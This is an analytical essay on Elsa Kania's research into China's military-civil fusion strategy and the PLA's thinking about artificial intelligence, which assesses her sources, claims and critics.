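# Elsa Kania on China's military-civil fusion and military artificial intelligence

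## Kania, her sources and the terms she uses

Elsa B. Kania is an American political scientist who studies the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, mainly by reading what the PLA's officers and engineers and the Party's leaders publish in Chinese. She is best known for her work on how the PLA expects artificial intelligence (AI) to change war, and on military-civil fusion (MCF), China's national strategy for sharing technology, talent and resources between its civilian and defence economies. American officials came to cite MCF as a reason for visa bans and investment restrictions. Kania agreed that the strategy deserved attention, but argued that several beliefs about it that were common in Washington were wrong.

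For most of that time she has worked from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to her CNAS biography, she is still an adjunct senior fellow in its technology and national security programme and holds a 2026 research fellowship at West Point's Modern War Institute. She has a Harvard doctorate, works in Mandarin and spent time in Beijing as a Boren Scholar. Erickson (2021), in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*, mentions that she also spent a summer as a Department of Defense analyst and worked in support of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute.

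Erickson summarised only a fraction of her publications, because there were so many. The main texts from 2017 to 2023 make a shorter list:

- February 2017: testimony on China's advanced weapons to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.
- November 2017: *Battlefield Singularity*, her CNAS report on Chinese military thinking about AI.
- July 2018: testimony to the House intelligence committee on Chinese threats to American research.
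- 2019: testimony on Chinese military AI in June, and *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, an article for the online journal The Strategy Bridge.
- January 2021: *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a CNAS policy brief with Lorand Laskai.
- May 2021: "Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs", in the Journal of Strategic Studies.
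- April 2023: *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to the same commission as in 2017.

Since then she has mostly studied command, meaning how Chinese officers make decisions and what systems they use. Command is the subject of her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, which she discussed on the podcast Sea Control, and of *Command Confrontation* (2025), a paper about the PLA and NATO that she wrote for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. In September 2025 she presented a paper at a University of Pennsylvania workshop on how American security cooperation with Taiwan affects Beijing's calculations.

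Kania's announced book, *Fighting to Innovate*, seems not to have been published. The Naval Institute Press was due to publish it in 2022, according to Erickson, or in 2023, according to the biography that accompanied Kania's testimony that year. An older Women's Media Center profile already describes her as the book's author and gives the subtitle *National Security and Technology in China's New Era*. CNAS's current biography mentions no book, and as of December 2026 there is no sign of a publisher's listing.

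### A policy older than Xi Jinping

State-owned conglomerates have long dominated China's arms industry, with few links to the commercial economy. Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the Party's attempt to connect the two. It is meant to work in both directions, and Chinese officials have a phrase for each. *Min can jun* means civilians taking part in military work, as when a commercial drone maker bids for an air force contract. *Jun zhuan min* means turning military assets to civilian use, as when an arms factory retools to make consumer goods.

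In her 2019 article, Kania starts the story in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began calling for civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*). Mao's policies had devastated the civilian economy, and Deng wanted military resources to help rebuild it. As the country grew richer, his successors became more interested in moving resources the other way, from commercial firms to the armed forces, but their efforts stalled. Kania and Laskai write that in the 1990s and 2000s private companies struggled to raise the capital or build the skills for defence work, while the PLA kept buying from its usual suppliers. Corruption played some part. In some cases, top officers on the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the PLA, appear to have stayed with the conglomerates they knew even when a private firm may have had something better.

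The leadership had a strong reason to keep trying to integrate the civilian and military sectors, because the Party had studied the fall of the Soviet Union and counted excessive military spending among its causes. Beijing therefore usually held increases in its own defence budget to 10 per cent or less, Kania writes, and looked to economic growth to supply the technology for a stronger army. Hu Jintao was still calling for integration in his report to the 2012 Party Congress.

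Xi Jinping stressed fusion from at least 2013 and raised it to a national strategy in 2015. Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article for The Diplomat, traces the strategy through official documents from then on. In March 2015, Xi called for the country to "deeply implement" it. That year's defence white paper included a subsection on it, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2016 listed the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In January 2017, the Party created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (the MCF Commission), headed by Xi. Every province then set up its own commission.

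The Chinese term for the policy changed from *junmin jiehe* ("integration") to *junmin ronghe* ("fusion"). Official translations often used "civil-military integration" for both, so English readers could easily have missed the change. Kania grants that it might look like semantics but thinks it is profound. *Jiehe* suggests bringing two things together, while *ronghe* suggests melting them into one, and the policy's scope grew as the term changed. MCF covers much more than acquiring foreign technology. It includes research, weapons, logistics, skilled people and the mobilisation of the country for war. Two of Kania's examples involve no invention. E-commerce companies supply the PLA Air Force with drones for deliveries, and shipping companies have joined drills in moving forces across the sea, which would be useful practice for a landing on Taiwan.

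Kania points to MCF's long history to rebut the belief that Xi invented it, the first myth in the 2021 brief. Martinson takes a much darker view of the policy and of the think-tank scholars who study it, but he also traces it back decades and credits Xi only with raising its status.

The conclusion she and Laskai draw from the history is more open to argument. They read Xi's personal attention and the new commission as signs that earlier reforms had stalled, and so as evidence of weakness in the Chinese system. They are probably right about the motive, but their reading is a poorer guide to the outcome, because the reformers who failed in the 1990s did not have a commission under the country's most powerful man. Kania and Laskai do allow that Xi's backing and the PLA's real demand for commercial technology may lead to breakthroughs, though given the history they remain somewhat sceptical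 about the future of the whole effort.

### The name fades, the offices stay

The phrase "military-civil fusion" was widespread in Chinese official writing for a few years after 2015 but is now hard to find. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) noted that it had become rarer in major policy documents, and that listed companies had begun obscuring the name of a state-run fund that invests in dual-use technology (products with both military and civilian uses). According to Martinson's chronology, Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, the same year it last appeared in the government's annual work report. The next two Five-Year Plan outlines, of March 2021 and 13 March 2026, left it out.

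Officials can use a vaguer phrase than "military-civil fusion". Xi spoke of building "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" in his report to the 2017 Party Congress, and in his 2022 report he kept that phrase but dropped the term "fusion".

The MCF organisation has continued even as the label has faded from use. The Party's charter, revised in 2022, still names the MCF development strategy and commits members to it. Shandong's provincial commission was active in 2025, Hainan has an MCF office, and Fujian's government website lists one among the province's Party and government bodies. There is less evidence of recent activity by the central commission, and the latest references to its office that Martinson reports date from 2022. He also found a slip in Guangdong's 2021 plan, which has no substantial passage on MCF but promises in an appendix a separate five-year plan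 for its "deep development". That separate plan has not been published.

Martinson concludes from this evidence that Beijing hid the policy because American countermeasures had made the name a liability. The timing is consistent with this, as is the behaviour of lower-level institutions. A laboratory that the PLA Navy Submarine Academy shares with a civilian marine institute in Qingdao removed "MCF" from its title but continued its work on undersea warfare. Martinson also infers from Guangdong's appendix that there is a secret national plan, which is a reasonable guess but still a guess. The surviving offices show that the bureaucracy persists, but their websites don't show whether they move much technology between the civilian and military sectors. American military writers still use the old name. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, treats MCF as an ongoing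 effort that brings together industry, universities and the defence sector.

### Informatization and intelligentization

Kania's work on AI depends on a second pair of Chinese terms, informatization (*xinxihua*) and intelligentization (*zhinenghua*), both of which are current. PLA writers divide military modernisation into stages, which Stokes (2024) defined briefly in testimony to Congress's China commission. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment, informatization means linking them to networks, and intelligentization means building AI and other emerging technologies into the force.

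In an informatized air defence unit, for example, an officer receives radar data from another unit over a datalink and decides how to respond. In an intelligentized unit, software would sort the data, rank the threats and suggest a response. Chinese military authors disagree about how much the officer should still decide.

The earlier stage took decades, which is useful context for forecasts about the later one. Kania's 2025 paper dates its start to 1973, when Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in automated command for the missile force. The Central Military Commission extended the effort to the whole PLA in 1978. Chinese strategists later studied the Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo as demonstrations of what networked forces could do. But the services had been acquiring separate systems that shared little information. A push for common standards in the early 2000s, followed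 by a new integrated command platform, began to fix that.

China's defence white paper of July 2019 called for faster intelligentization. A year later Beijing set the goal of speeding up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together by 2027, so the "stages" now overlap. A single brigade may be waiting for new vehicles, better networks and AI software at the same time. "Intelligentized" therefore describes what the PLA wants to become. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to see major obstacles to integrating AI, and new vulnerabilities that an enemy could exploit.

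### Reading an army from its publications

Kania's work is open-source analysis, based on published material. *Command Confrontation* states that everything in it comes from open sources. Over the years, her footnotes have cited Party Congress reports, white papers, People's Daily and PLA Daily, officers' textbooks, the journal China Military Science, engineering journals, company news and trade fairs. She occasionally draws on conversations as well. She knew that a 1990s report on civil-military integration by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment still had readers in China partly because people brought it up, unprompted, when she was in Beijing.

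Of these sources, leaders' speeches and state plans are the best evidence of declared priorities, but they are also the most affected by deliberate omission. Martinson gives an example from July 2013, when Xi spoke to the Politburo about making China a maritime power. The Xinhua news agency's summary did not mention the navy, but staff at Xiamen University then put the full text online by mistake, and in it Xi called for faster naval modernisation. Martinson argues that scholars who rely on authoritative documents have consistently underestimated China's military ambitions, and his main evidence is the disappearance of MCF from the plans.

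The charge applies less to the textbooks and journals that Kania reads most closely. In them, officers and scientists develop concepts, disagree with one another, and are often candid about what is going badly. Admissions of failure are usually better evidence than boasts, though authors can also complain about backwardness to get more money. It is harder to know whom an author speaks for, so Kania usually gives the writer's institution and says whether an idea recurs. For instance, when she reports that the PLA aspires to "design" future wars, she cites a January 2016 PLA Daily article, identifies its author as a member of the Academy of Military Sciences, and adds that the concept appears in several other commentaries.

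The repetition of an idea across Chinese articles is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere, because the writers may all be drawing on the same official speech. In *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, Fritz found that the use of "fusion" in Chinese academic writing followed the same pattern as in the Five-Year Plans, and took this as a sign that the government's promotion of the term had reached the scholars. Kania, however, argues in her dissertation that networks of experts, reacting to guidance from the top, build the concepts that later reshape how the PLA commands its forces, and she traces those concepts through to changes in structure, systems and training. If she is right, the essays are worth reading even when they echo one another, because they influence what the PLA does next, though they may be years ahead of its practice.

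Company news, exhibitions and reports of new laboratories bring the analyst closer to funded projects, but an announcement doesn't show that the military bought anything. Kania reports that one exhibit at a 2019 MCF fair in Beijing was an armoured vehicle that could launch a dozen drones. This is evidence that somebody built the vehicle and hoped to sell it to the military, but not that the PLA bought one or that a unit has learned to use it.

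Published sources are weakest on fielded capability, and secret programmes appear in them at most as a stray line in an appendix. For AI in command, Nouwens suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* using the performance of related decision-making software in Chinese civilian life as a proxy for the PLA's likely progress. This is sensible, but it only works if civilian technology passes readily into the armed forces, which China has had great trouble achieving in forty years of integration and fusion.

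## Evidence from Chinese military writings: Battlefield Singularity

When Kania published *Battlefield Singularity* in November 2017, the PLA did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI, so she had to infer its thinking from what its officers and engineers published. Her main conclusion was that the PLA hoped to use AI to overtake the United States and no longer wanted only to exploit weak points in American forces.

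### Lessons from the Pentagon and a board game

The PLA had been slow to network its forces, and in the 2010s its writers feared falling a generation behind again. So they studied the Third Offset, the American strategy of the mid-2010s that sought a new military edge through AI and autonomy. They also took a particular interest in Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA wanted software that would generate possible courses of action for a commander during a battle, predict how each might turn out and assess the effects of a decision. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led work on computerised war games at the PLA's National Defense University, analysed the project at length in a 2016 lecture. An academic from the same university asked Kania about it.

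In March 2016, Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The PLA's leading academies sent people to a workshop on what the match meant for military command, and the journal China Military Science printed a summary in April. In August, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission wrote in a Party journal that AlphaGo had shown AI's "tremendous potential" for command, planning and decision support. That article carries more weight than any single officer's commentary, because the department was responsible for building the PLA's joint command system. The PLA's interest predated AlphaGo, since one of its teams had already been working on smarter command software for ten years.

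In PLA Daily, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weak because both Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Chen and Zhou recognized some of the difficulty. Kania took much of her account of the obstacles to AI command from their article: armies have too little data to train the software, especially about the enemy, and the "art of command" still seems beyond automation.

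Since the 1990s, the PLA had invested in what it called "trump card" weapons, which target vulnerable parts of American battle networks. Kania thought AI was changing that ambition. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, spoke of *wandao chaoche*, or overtaking on a bend, meaning that a military that is behind in ships and aircraft may get ahead if AI changes what counts as military power. Kania expected the older approach to survive alongside the new one, for instance in drone swarms that could saturate an aircraft carrier's defences.

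Kania's evidence about China's intentions is good, because Liu and Xi both talked openly of closing the gap or getting ahead. Her evidence that China could do so is more mixed and mostly civilian. Chinese researchers had published more papers on deep learning than Americans had since 2014, but LinkedIn data from early 2017 showed 50,000 filled AI jobs in China against 850,000 in the United States. In a June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge, Kania had described dominance in emerging technologies as highly contested. By November she was calling China a "true peer competitor", a strong claim given that she described its military's AI as still at the stage of speculation and experiment.

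### One article behind the title

The report's title comes from a prediction that a battlefield "singularity" is approaching, a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to keep up. In her summary, Kania attributes the prediction to "certain PLA thinkers", but the endnote to that sentence and the three notes to the fuller discussion all cite one article, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. China Military Online published it on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee.

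The argument is that AI lets a force observe, decide and act faster, and so take the initiative. As the tempo rises, a commander who approves every decision slows everything down. Humans therefore move from being in the loop, where they take each decision, to being on the loop, where they supervise and can intervene. Machines do most of the fighting while people plan, administer and command. Ship-borne missile defences already rely heavily on automation because a crew may have only seconds to react.

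This shift has wider support than the word "singularity" does. As early as 2010, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology distinguished between humans in the loop and humans on the loop in a paper on drones. In 2016 the university sought to patent a way for one operator to control several drones. This is ordinary engineering, because someone responsible for six aircraft can't steer each of them all the time. Kania also cites two National Defense University professors who wrote in China Military Science in July 2016 about the growing need for speed in command.

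Kania's wording sometimes goes further than her source. The humans in Chen's scenario keep ultimate authority, but in the summary Kania warns that the PLA may be less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop. Later in the report she says the PLA is unlikely to move to full autonomy imminently, and doubts that it had reached any consensus.

She also gives a reason to think that PLA commanders would refuse to hand control to AI. They tend to keep decisions at high levels, and modern communications have strengthened this tendency. Through "skip-echelon command", a senior officer can bypass the chain of command and direct a single unit. A senior officer who won't trust a battalion commander with a decision may not trust an algorithm with it either. The Party also has reason to be cautious about machines that might embarrass it. In 2017, Tencent shut down two chatbots that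 had criticised the Party.

But the same distrust could push the PLA towards automation. A general who thinks his officers are badly trained might prefer software, and Kania quotes a prediction by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that authoritarian regimes will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". The cultural argument fits both outcomes, so it doesn't predict very much. It is more useful to ask who gains control from a particular system. Software that gathers information for a general and suggests orders would strengthen central command, whereas a drone that picks its own targets would weaken it. If Kania is right about the culture, the PLA should accept the general's software much more readily than the drone.

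### Swarms, a war game and an "external brain"

Kania lists many possible applications, from robot boats to missile guidance. Drone swarms were among the most publicised. In November 2016, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), working with Tsinghua University and a private company, showed 67 small fixed-wing drones coordinating their own flight. In June 2017 it flew 119, using catapults to help launch them. Media reports on CETC's work included a computer-generated sequence in which a swarm finds and dive-bombs a missile launcher. At Beijing's Military Museum, Kania saw an exhibit depicting a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier.

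CETC had shown that it could keep about a hundred cheap aircraft in formation. It is harder to find a moving ship, to carry a useful warhead far enough to reach it, or to stay in contact while the enemy jams the radio. Nothing in Kania's account suggests CETC tested any of these.

In September 2017, the program CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by 7 to 1 in a national war-gaming final at the National Defense University. A war game is closer to war than Go is, but its designers still decide in advance what a missile can hit and how to keep score, so the result shows that the program was good at that game. That skill could still be useful, because Hu Xiaofeng wanted an AI "Blue Force" (the PLA's name for the mock enemy in an exercise) for officers to train against.

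Liu Zhong's command-support system was closer to operational use. His team at the National University of Defense Technology began work in 2006 on building AI into the PLA's command software. By December 2015, the team had reportedly supplied a new system to some units, at least for trials, and Chinese writers were calling it an "external brain" for commanders. Kania's information about the system comes mostly from admiring profiles of Liu that official media published that month. She acknowledges that they contain little detail about what the software could do. Their praise could apply equally to a tool that fills in planning templates or one that devises an attack.

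Some of the mundane examples are more convincing. A translation company listed a regional PLA command among its partners, and Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, described how the PLA used its video technology to record and analyse training exercises. These are companies' accounts of their own sales, but commercial software could easily do these tasks in 2017.

The PLA's research spending should be even better evidence. Kania reports that the PLA was funding automatic target recognition, data links for swarms, and software that would use deep learning to help fighter pilots make decisions. This funding shows that somebody in the PLA wanted these technologies enough to pay for research, though not that the research worked. Readers can't check much of this part of the report, because most of the endnotes for these projects list the sources only as available on request.

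### Fusion as a "structural advantage"

Private companies were leading AI development, so Kania thought a great deal depended on whether the PLA could use their work. If MCF moved commercial advances quickly into military service, it could give China a "structural advantage". The Pentagon had to court companies through bodies such as DIUx, its unit for buying commercial technology, and some companies didn't want military work. When Google bought DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, it reportedly had to agree not to use DeepMind's research for military purposes.

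Kania cited several new links between the PLA and China's civilian institutions. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had received a licence in 2014 to do business with the PLA, and Tsinghua was planning a military-civil fusion laboratory. But she also named serious obstacles. The PLA might remain loyal to its usual suppliers, private firms had trouble meeting its standards, and some might not be eager to cooperate. Liu Guozhi had warned about duplicated work and the lack of common standards. The technology also needed adapting, since software that recognises faces in a shopping centre needs different training data before it can pick out a camouflaged tank.

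Kania was more optimistic about MCF's prospects in 2017 than in her 2021 brief with Laskai, though she already recognized most of the reasons for doubt. She based her 2017 assessment on new commissions, plans and laboratories, most of them too recent to have produced anything.

She made three groups of recommendations to the US government:

- **Understand the challenge.** The Pentagon should fund research on China's defence innovation and run war games between forces with different command cultures.
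- **Build a long-term national strategy.** Washington should pay for basic research, attract talented people, work more closely with companies and restrict sensitive transfers, for example of specialised AI chips.
- **Reduce the risk of escalation.** The Pentagon should test AI systems thoroughly, study how they might fail in a crisis, and support unofficial or semi-official talks with China.

Kania argued that China's own research would remain a strategic challenge even if the United States somehow stopped every transfer of technology.

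### More caution about weapons

In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kania (2020) examined the PLA's actual capabilities more closely. The PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, and concluded that nobody could judge the maturity of its systems with high confidence from public information.

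The PLA had plenty of unmanned equipment. Its air force was using the GJ-1 and GJ-2 drones for reconnaissance and precision strikes, and an underwater glider had taken part in exercises in the South China Sea in 2018. The PLA had also reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy. But a remotely piloted vehicle can look exactly like an autonomous one. The GJ-1's designer called it "highly intelligent" and described how it could land by itself in unexpected conditions, which is useful but requires much less autonomy than choosing a target.

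Kania had also become more worried that the PLA, in its hurry to gain an advantage, might field weapons that were unsafe, poorly tested or didn't work. In 2017 she had found little Chinese discussion of the law and ethics of military AI. By 2020 some Chinese military scientists were debating both, along with safety, which she welcomed.

Kania had less faith in Beijing's diplomacy. At a UN meeting in April 2018, China proposed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only machines that could not be stopped once started, attacked indiscriminately, and kept learning in the field. She pointed out that no military appeared to want a weapon its operators couldn't switch off. China could therefore support the ban while still developing almost everything it was working on.

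In her 2021 journal article, Kania still argued that the PLA wanted to overtake the US military, but she treated the singularity more cautiously. In a note, she wrote that she did not consider Chen Hanghui's article official or entirely authoritative, though she saw similar ideas recurring elsewhere. She also acknowledged that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical about AI, and that the vocabulary of humans in, on and out of the loop came from American debates. The article represents the evidence more fairly than the 2017 summary, which did not make clear that the notes cited only one man for the "thinkers".

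### What 52 other articles show

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) provide a useful check in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. They collected 52 articles that Chinese official media published between October 2017 and December 2020, more than two thirds of them in PLA Daily, and sorted them by theme. The period began on the day Xi told the Party Congress to speed up military intelligentization, so all the articles appeared after the leadership had endorsed the idea.

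Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command, especially of strategy, but to control machines more loosely in the fighting itself. Of the 52 articles, 34 discussed cooperation between humans and machines. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people because war would become too fast and complicated. One cited AlphaGo's victory over Lee and predicted that neural networks would take people "out of the loop". Another writer warned that giving machines total autonomy would be a disaster for the human race. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of what intelligent warfare is.

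Kania's phrase "certain PLA thinkers" was accurate, because others shared Chen's view but they were a minority. The title of her report made the view look more central than it was.

The majority view may be less firmly held than it appears. Some of the writers drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. An officer writing in PLA Daily has good reason to repeat this whatever he privately thinks about AI. But many also gave practical arguments. They thought human commanders were better at deception and improvisation, and pointed out that AI depends on electricity, networks and data that an enemy can attack.

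Kania also suggests that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around its poorly trained or untrusted officers, but the articles sampled in the CNA study do not support this. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot do basic parts of their job, such as judging a situation or making a decision. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed using AI to make up for this kind of failing. Officers may make this proposal in private or in journals with fewer readers, since it would be awkward to suggest replacing their colleagues in a newspaper. Still, Kania's idea remains an inference about what the PLA might want.

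### How seriously to take the theorists

Some PLA writers are unreliable even about existing technology. One author in the CNA sample repeated unnamed media reports that the US military had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007, and that Russia had a "zombie gun" for controlling people's thoughts. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that such articles may not match technical reality or the AI that the PLA is really developing, so not every essay about future war can be read as a statement of Chinese plans.

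Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls high-level strategies poor indicators of how AI is developing in practice and recommends also reading what PLA officers write. This supports Kania's method, provided that the officers know the work they are writing about. For example, Hu Xiaofeng is a much better source on war games than a newspaper commentator is on mind control.

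The PLA's vagueness limits what even an expert reader can learn from its writings. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA had still not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare after years of promoting the term, and deliberately kept its definitions loose.

Noon, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, also questions whether China is close to a military revolution or just stumbling along a path like the one the US military took after the Cold War. This is a difficulty for *Battlefield Singularity* because many of the ideas Kania found in Chinese writing started in the United States. A PLA officer who praises a system like Deep Green may be describing what DARPA once hoped to build, and we need other evidence to know whether the PLA can build it. The obstacles that worried PLA decision-makers in 2026, according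 to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, suggest that the PLA has become less sure.

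## Evidence from institutions, laws and company counts

After 2017, Kania relied less on what officers wrote and more on the offices China had set up for military-civil fusion (MCF), the laws that governed it and the number of companies that took part. She used this evidence mostly to ease alarm about MCF, arguing that China had borrowed much of it from the United States and was still far from matching the American system.

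### Copies of DARPA and DIUx

In *Chinese and Russian Defense Innovation, with American Characteristics*, Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, and Kania (2018) described Chinese and Russian "knockoffs" of two Pentagon bodies, DARPA and DIUx. Russia had founded its version of DARPA in 2012. China's nearest equivalent to DARPA was the Science and Technology Commission, which military reforms had moved up from the old armaments department to the Central Military Commission. In March 2018, the Science and Technology Commission launched a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, to find commercial technology that the PLA could use. Some Chinese reports called the group "China's DIUx". Its early projects included software for recognising targets.

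The PLA also began holding prize contests, as DARPA often does. In 2018 the air force announced a drone-swarm contest open to universities, private companies and even hobbyists, and promised to give the winners' technology priority in its future projects.

In her 2019 article for The Strategy Bridge, Kania added evidence that Chinese analysts had studied the American system closely. They still cited the Office of Technology Assessment's 1994 report as an example of how to save money with commercial technology, and they used the term *junmin ronghe* to describe American practice. State media often repeated the figure that 85 per cent of the US military's core technology came from the private sector.

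This is good evidence that China studied American institutions, but not that its copies of them worked. The Shenzhen group's nickname in the press shows what the group was for, but not whether the PLA bought anything it found. Some of the similarity might have appeared without copying, since an army that wants commercial technology needs somebody to deal with companies.

Kania conceded large differences between the American and Chinese systems. The American system had developed over decades, starting in the Second World War, while Beijing was trying to build one quickly through plans that extended down to city governments. MCF also covered far more than the Pentagon's partnerships with companies. American companies could refuse military work. Google had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested, and Bendett and Kania thought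 China was unlikely to tolerate that kind of dissent.

In Foreign Policy in early 2021, Emily Weinstein, a China analyst at CSET, described how readily Chinese companies help the state. She cited a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military, and quoted a former senior CIA official who said that Tencent helps China's security services whenever they need it. If the official is right, China's largest companies are in a very different position from Google, even if the Pentagon's offices and China's look alike.

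Kania had already made a similar point in her August 2018 article "China's AI Giants Can't Say No to the Party". But she doubted that power over companies was enough to make MCF work. In the 2021 CNAS brief, Kania and Laskai treat that power partly as a handicap, because a company that can't protect its technology from the state has a reason to avoid military work, whereas American firms can rely on the courts. They also note that a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers (the F-35 fighter has nearly 1,900), and that nobody can run such a network by threatening suppliers one at a time.

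A government can force a company to hand over a database in an afternoon, but it is much harder to force good engineers to spend five years making a drone work. Weinstein's Tencent example involves the kind of help a state can compel quickly, whereas most of what MCF is supposed to achieve depends on long engineering work.

### Thirty-five funds and one small office

The second myth in the 2021 brief is that MCF gives China a clear and perhaps decisive military advantage. Money is the most visible sign of such an advantage. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 funds created since 2015 to invest in companies connected with MCF, with an expected total of $68.5 billion. DIU (formerly DIUx) had a budget of $44 million in 2019, so China appears to have outspent it by a factor of more than 1,500.

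The comparison is misleading because the Chinese figure is a total for several years and the American one is for a single year. Most Chinese government funds also need outside investors to provide about two thirds of the money, and officials often announce the target rather than the amount raised. If only the government's third arrived and the funds spent it over ten years, they would spend about $2.3 billion a year, roughly 50 times DIU's budget.

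Fifty times is still a lot, but DIU is a poor comparison because it is a small office for buying commercial products, and most American defence research money goes elsewhere. The Chinese funds published too little for anyone to judge their results. Kania and Laskai cite reports of "turmoil and greed" at some of them, and wonder whether others were simply passing money back to the state-owned arms conglomerates.

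Kania and Laskai also argue against a decisive advantage from military-civil fusion because state conglomerates dominate the market. Xi had largely given up on reforming big state companies. A private firm trying to compete with them might spend a million yuan (about $141,000) and several years getting its licences. Kania and Laskai did see some success in drones, robotics, satellite launches and small satellites, all fields where China already had lively commercial companies.

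Weinstein found the unfinished state of MCF less reassuring. Chinese leaders say they still have a long way to go in integrating the civilian and military sectors, but civilian organisations across the country already help the armed forces. If an incomplete strategy can do this, she wrote, a successful one "could be catastrophic" for the United States and its allies. She is right that "fusion" is a very high standard. The PLA could gain a great deal from a policy that fell well short of it, and Kania and Laskai sometimes treat evidence that MCF is unfinished as proof that it is weak. But supporting the word "catastrophic" requires evidence of how much the help benefits the PLA, as well as a list of organisations that provide it.

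### What Chinese law requires

In August 2019, the investor Peter Thiel wrote in the New York Times that Xi had added MCF to the Communist Party's constitution, and that this "mandates" sharing all research done in China with the PLA. In October, Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China, even foreign ones, had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said much the same in January 2020, adding that the duty applied to researchers and came "under penalty of law".

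Since October 2017, the Party constitution has listed military-civil fusion last among seven strategies for the Party to implement. The constitution binds only Party members, and the passage gives no instruction about sharing.

Kania also made mistakes about this passage. In 2019 she wrote that MCF was not in the Party constitution at all. The 2021 brief corrects this and quotes the text, but wrongly implies that Thiel had confused the Party's constitution with the national one. Thiel named the Party's constitution in the sentence that Kania quoted in 2019, though he was wrong about what it required.

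Kania and Laskai found no statute that made participation compulsory either. A law to promote MCF had been on the legislative agenda since 2012. A draft existed by autumn 2018, but it made little progress over the next two years. Chinese experts complained about the gap, because PLA regulations don't bind civilians and it was unclear who would own the intellectual property from joint projects. Kania and Laskai argue that Beijing would hardly need a new law if it already had all the powers Pence described. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a government that could already compel companies to help might still want a law to set rules on patents and procurement.

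Pompeo could have made a better case by citing China's general security laws. The National Security Law of 2015 gives every citizen and enterprise a duty to safeguard national security, which the Party defines to include economic and technological security. Under the National Defence Law of 1997, anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations" can be punished. Neither law explicitly requires companies to hand technology to the PLA, but an official could interpret the wording that way. Kania and Laskai reply that the 1997 duty had been in force for more than twenty years, during which companies and the military had cooperated very little. The duty may frighten companies, but it is too vague to direct what they build.

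They also admit that if the military badly wants something from a company, it can get it by pressure, without a law. But they give examples of companies that resisted the state. When the internet regulator asked the taxi-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi stalled and then delivered it as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. These examples show that big companies could obstruct civilian regulators, but they don't show that companies could refuse the PLA, and the brief also describes how Xi was tightening control through Party committees inside companies. Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law, but closer to the truth in suggesting that companies would have to comply if the state insisted.

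If companies join MCF mainly for money and favour, Washington can discourage those with foreign customers by making military work expensive for them. That policy would be pointless if companies had no choice about joining.

### Two per cent of companies

The last myth is that nearly every Chinese enterprise takes part in MCF, so any collaboration with a Chinese partner probably ends up helping the PLA. In Defense One (2021), Kania and Laskai cited the attempted TikTok ban as an example of where this belief leads. The Trump administration had called the app's owner an "active" participant in MCF but could produce little evidence of harm to national security. Kania and Laskai thought the worry had some basis, and said that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

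Their main evidence against the myth is an estimate by Chinese experts that only 2 per cent of China's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles. The figure for 2010 was under 1 per cent. The number of licensed companies also appears small. About 1,000 private companies held the certificate for developing or producing weapons at the start of 2016, only 300 more than in 2010. By 2018, some 2,300 held a separate permit to manufacture military equipment, and many of them probably also held the weapons certificate.

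These figures refute "nearly every" but can't support much more. The share of firms doing defence work had at least doubled in nine years, which Kania and Laskai call "only marginal progress". The percentage also gives a ten-person parts supplier the same weight as Baidu. The brief points out that many suppliers don't need the weapons certificate. A company that does no military work today can still sell its product to a firm that does.

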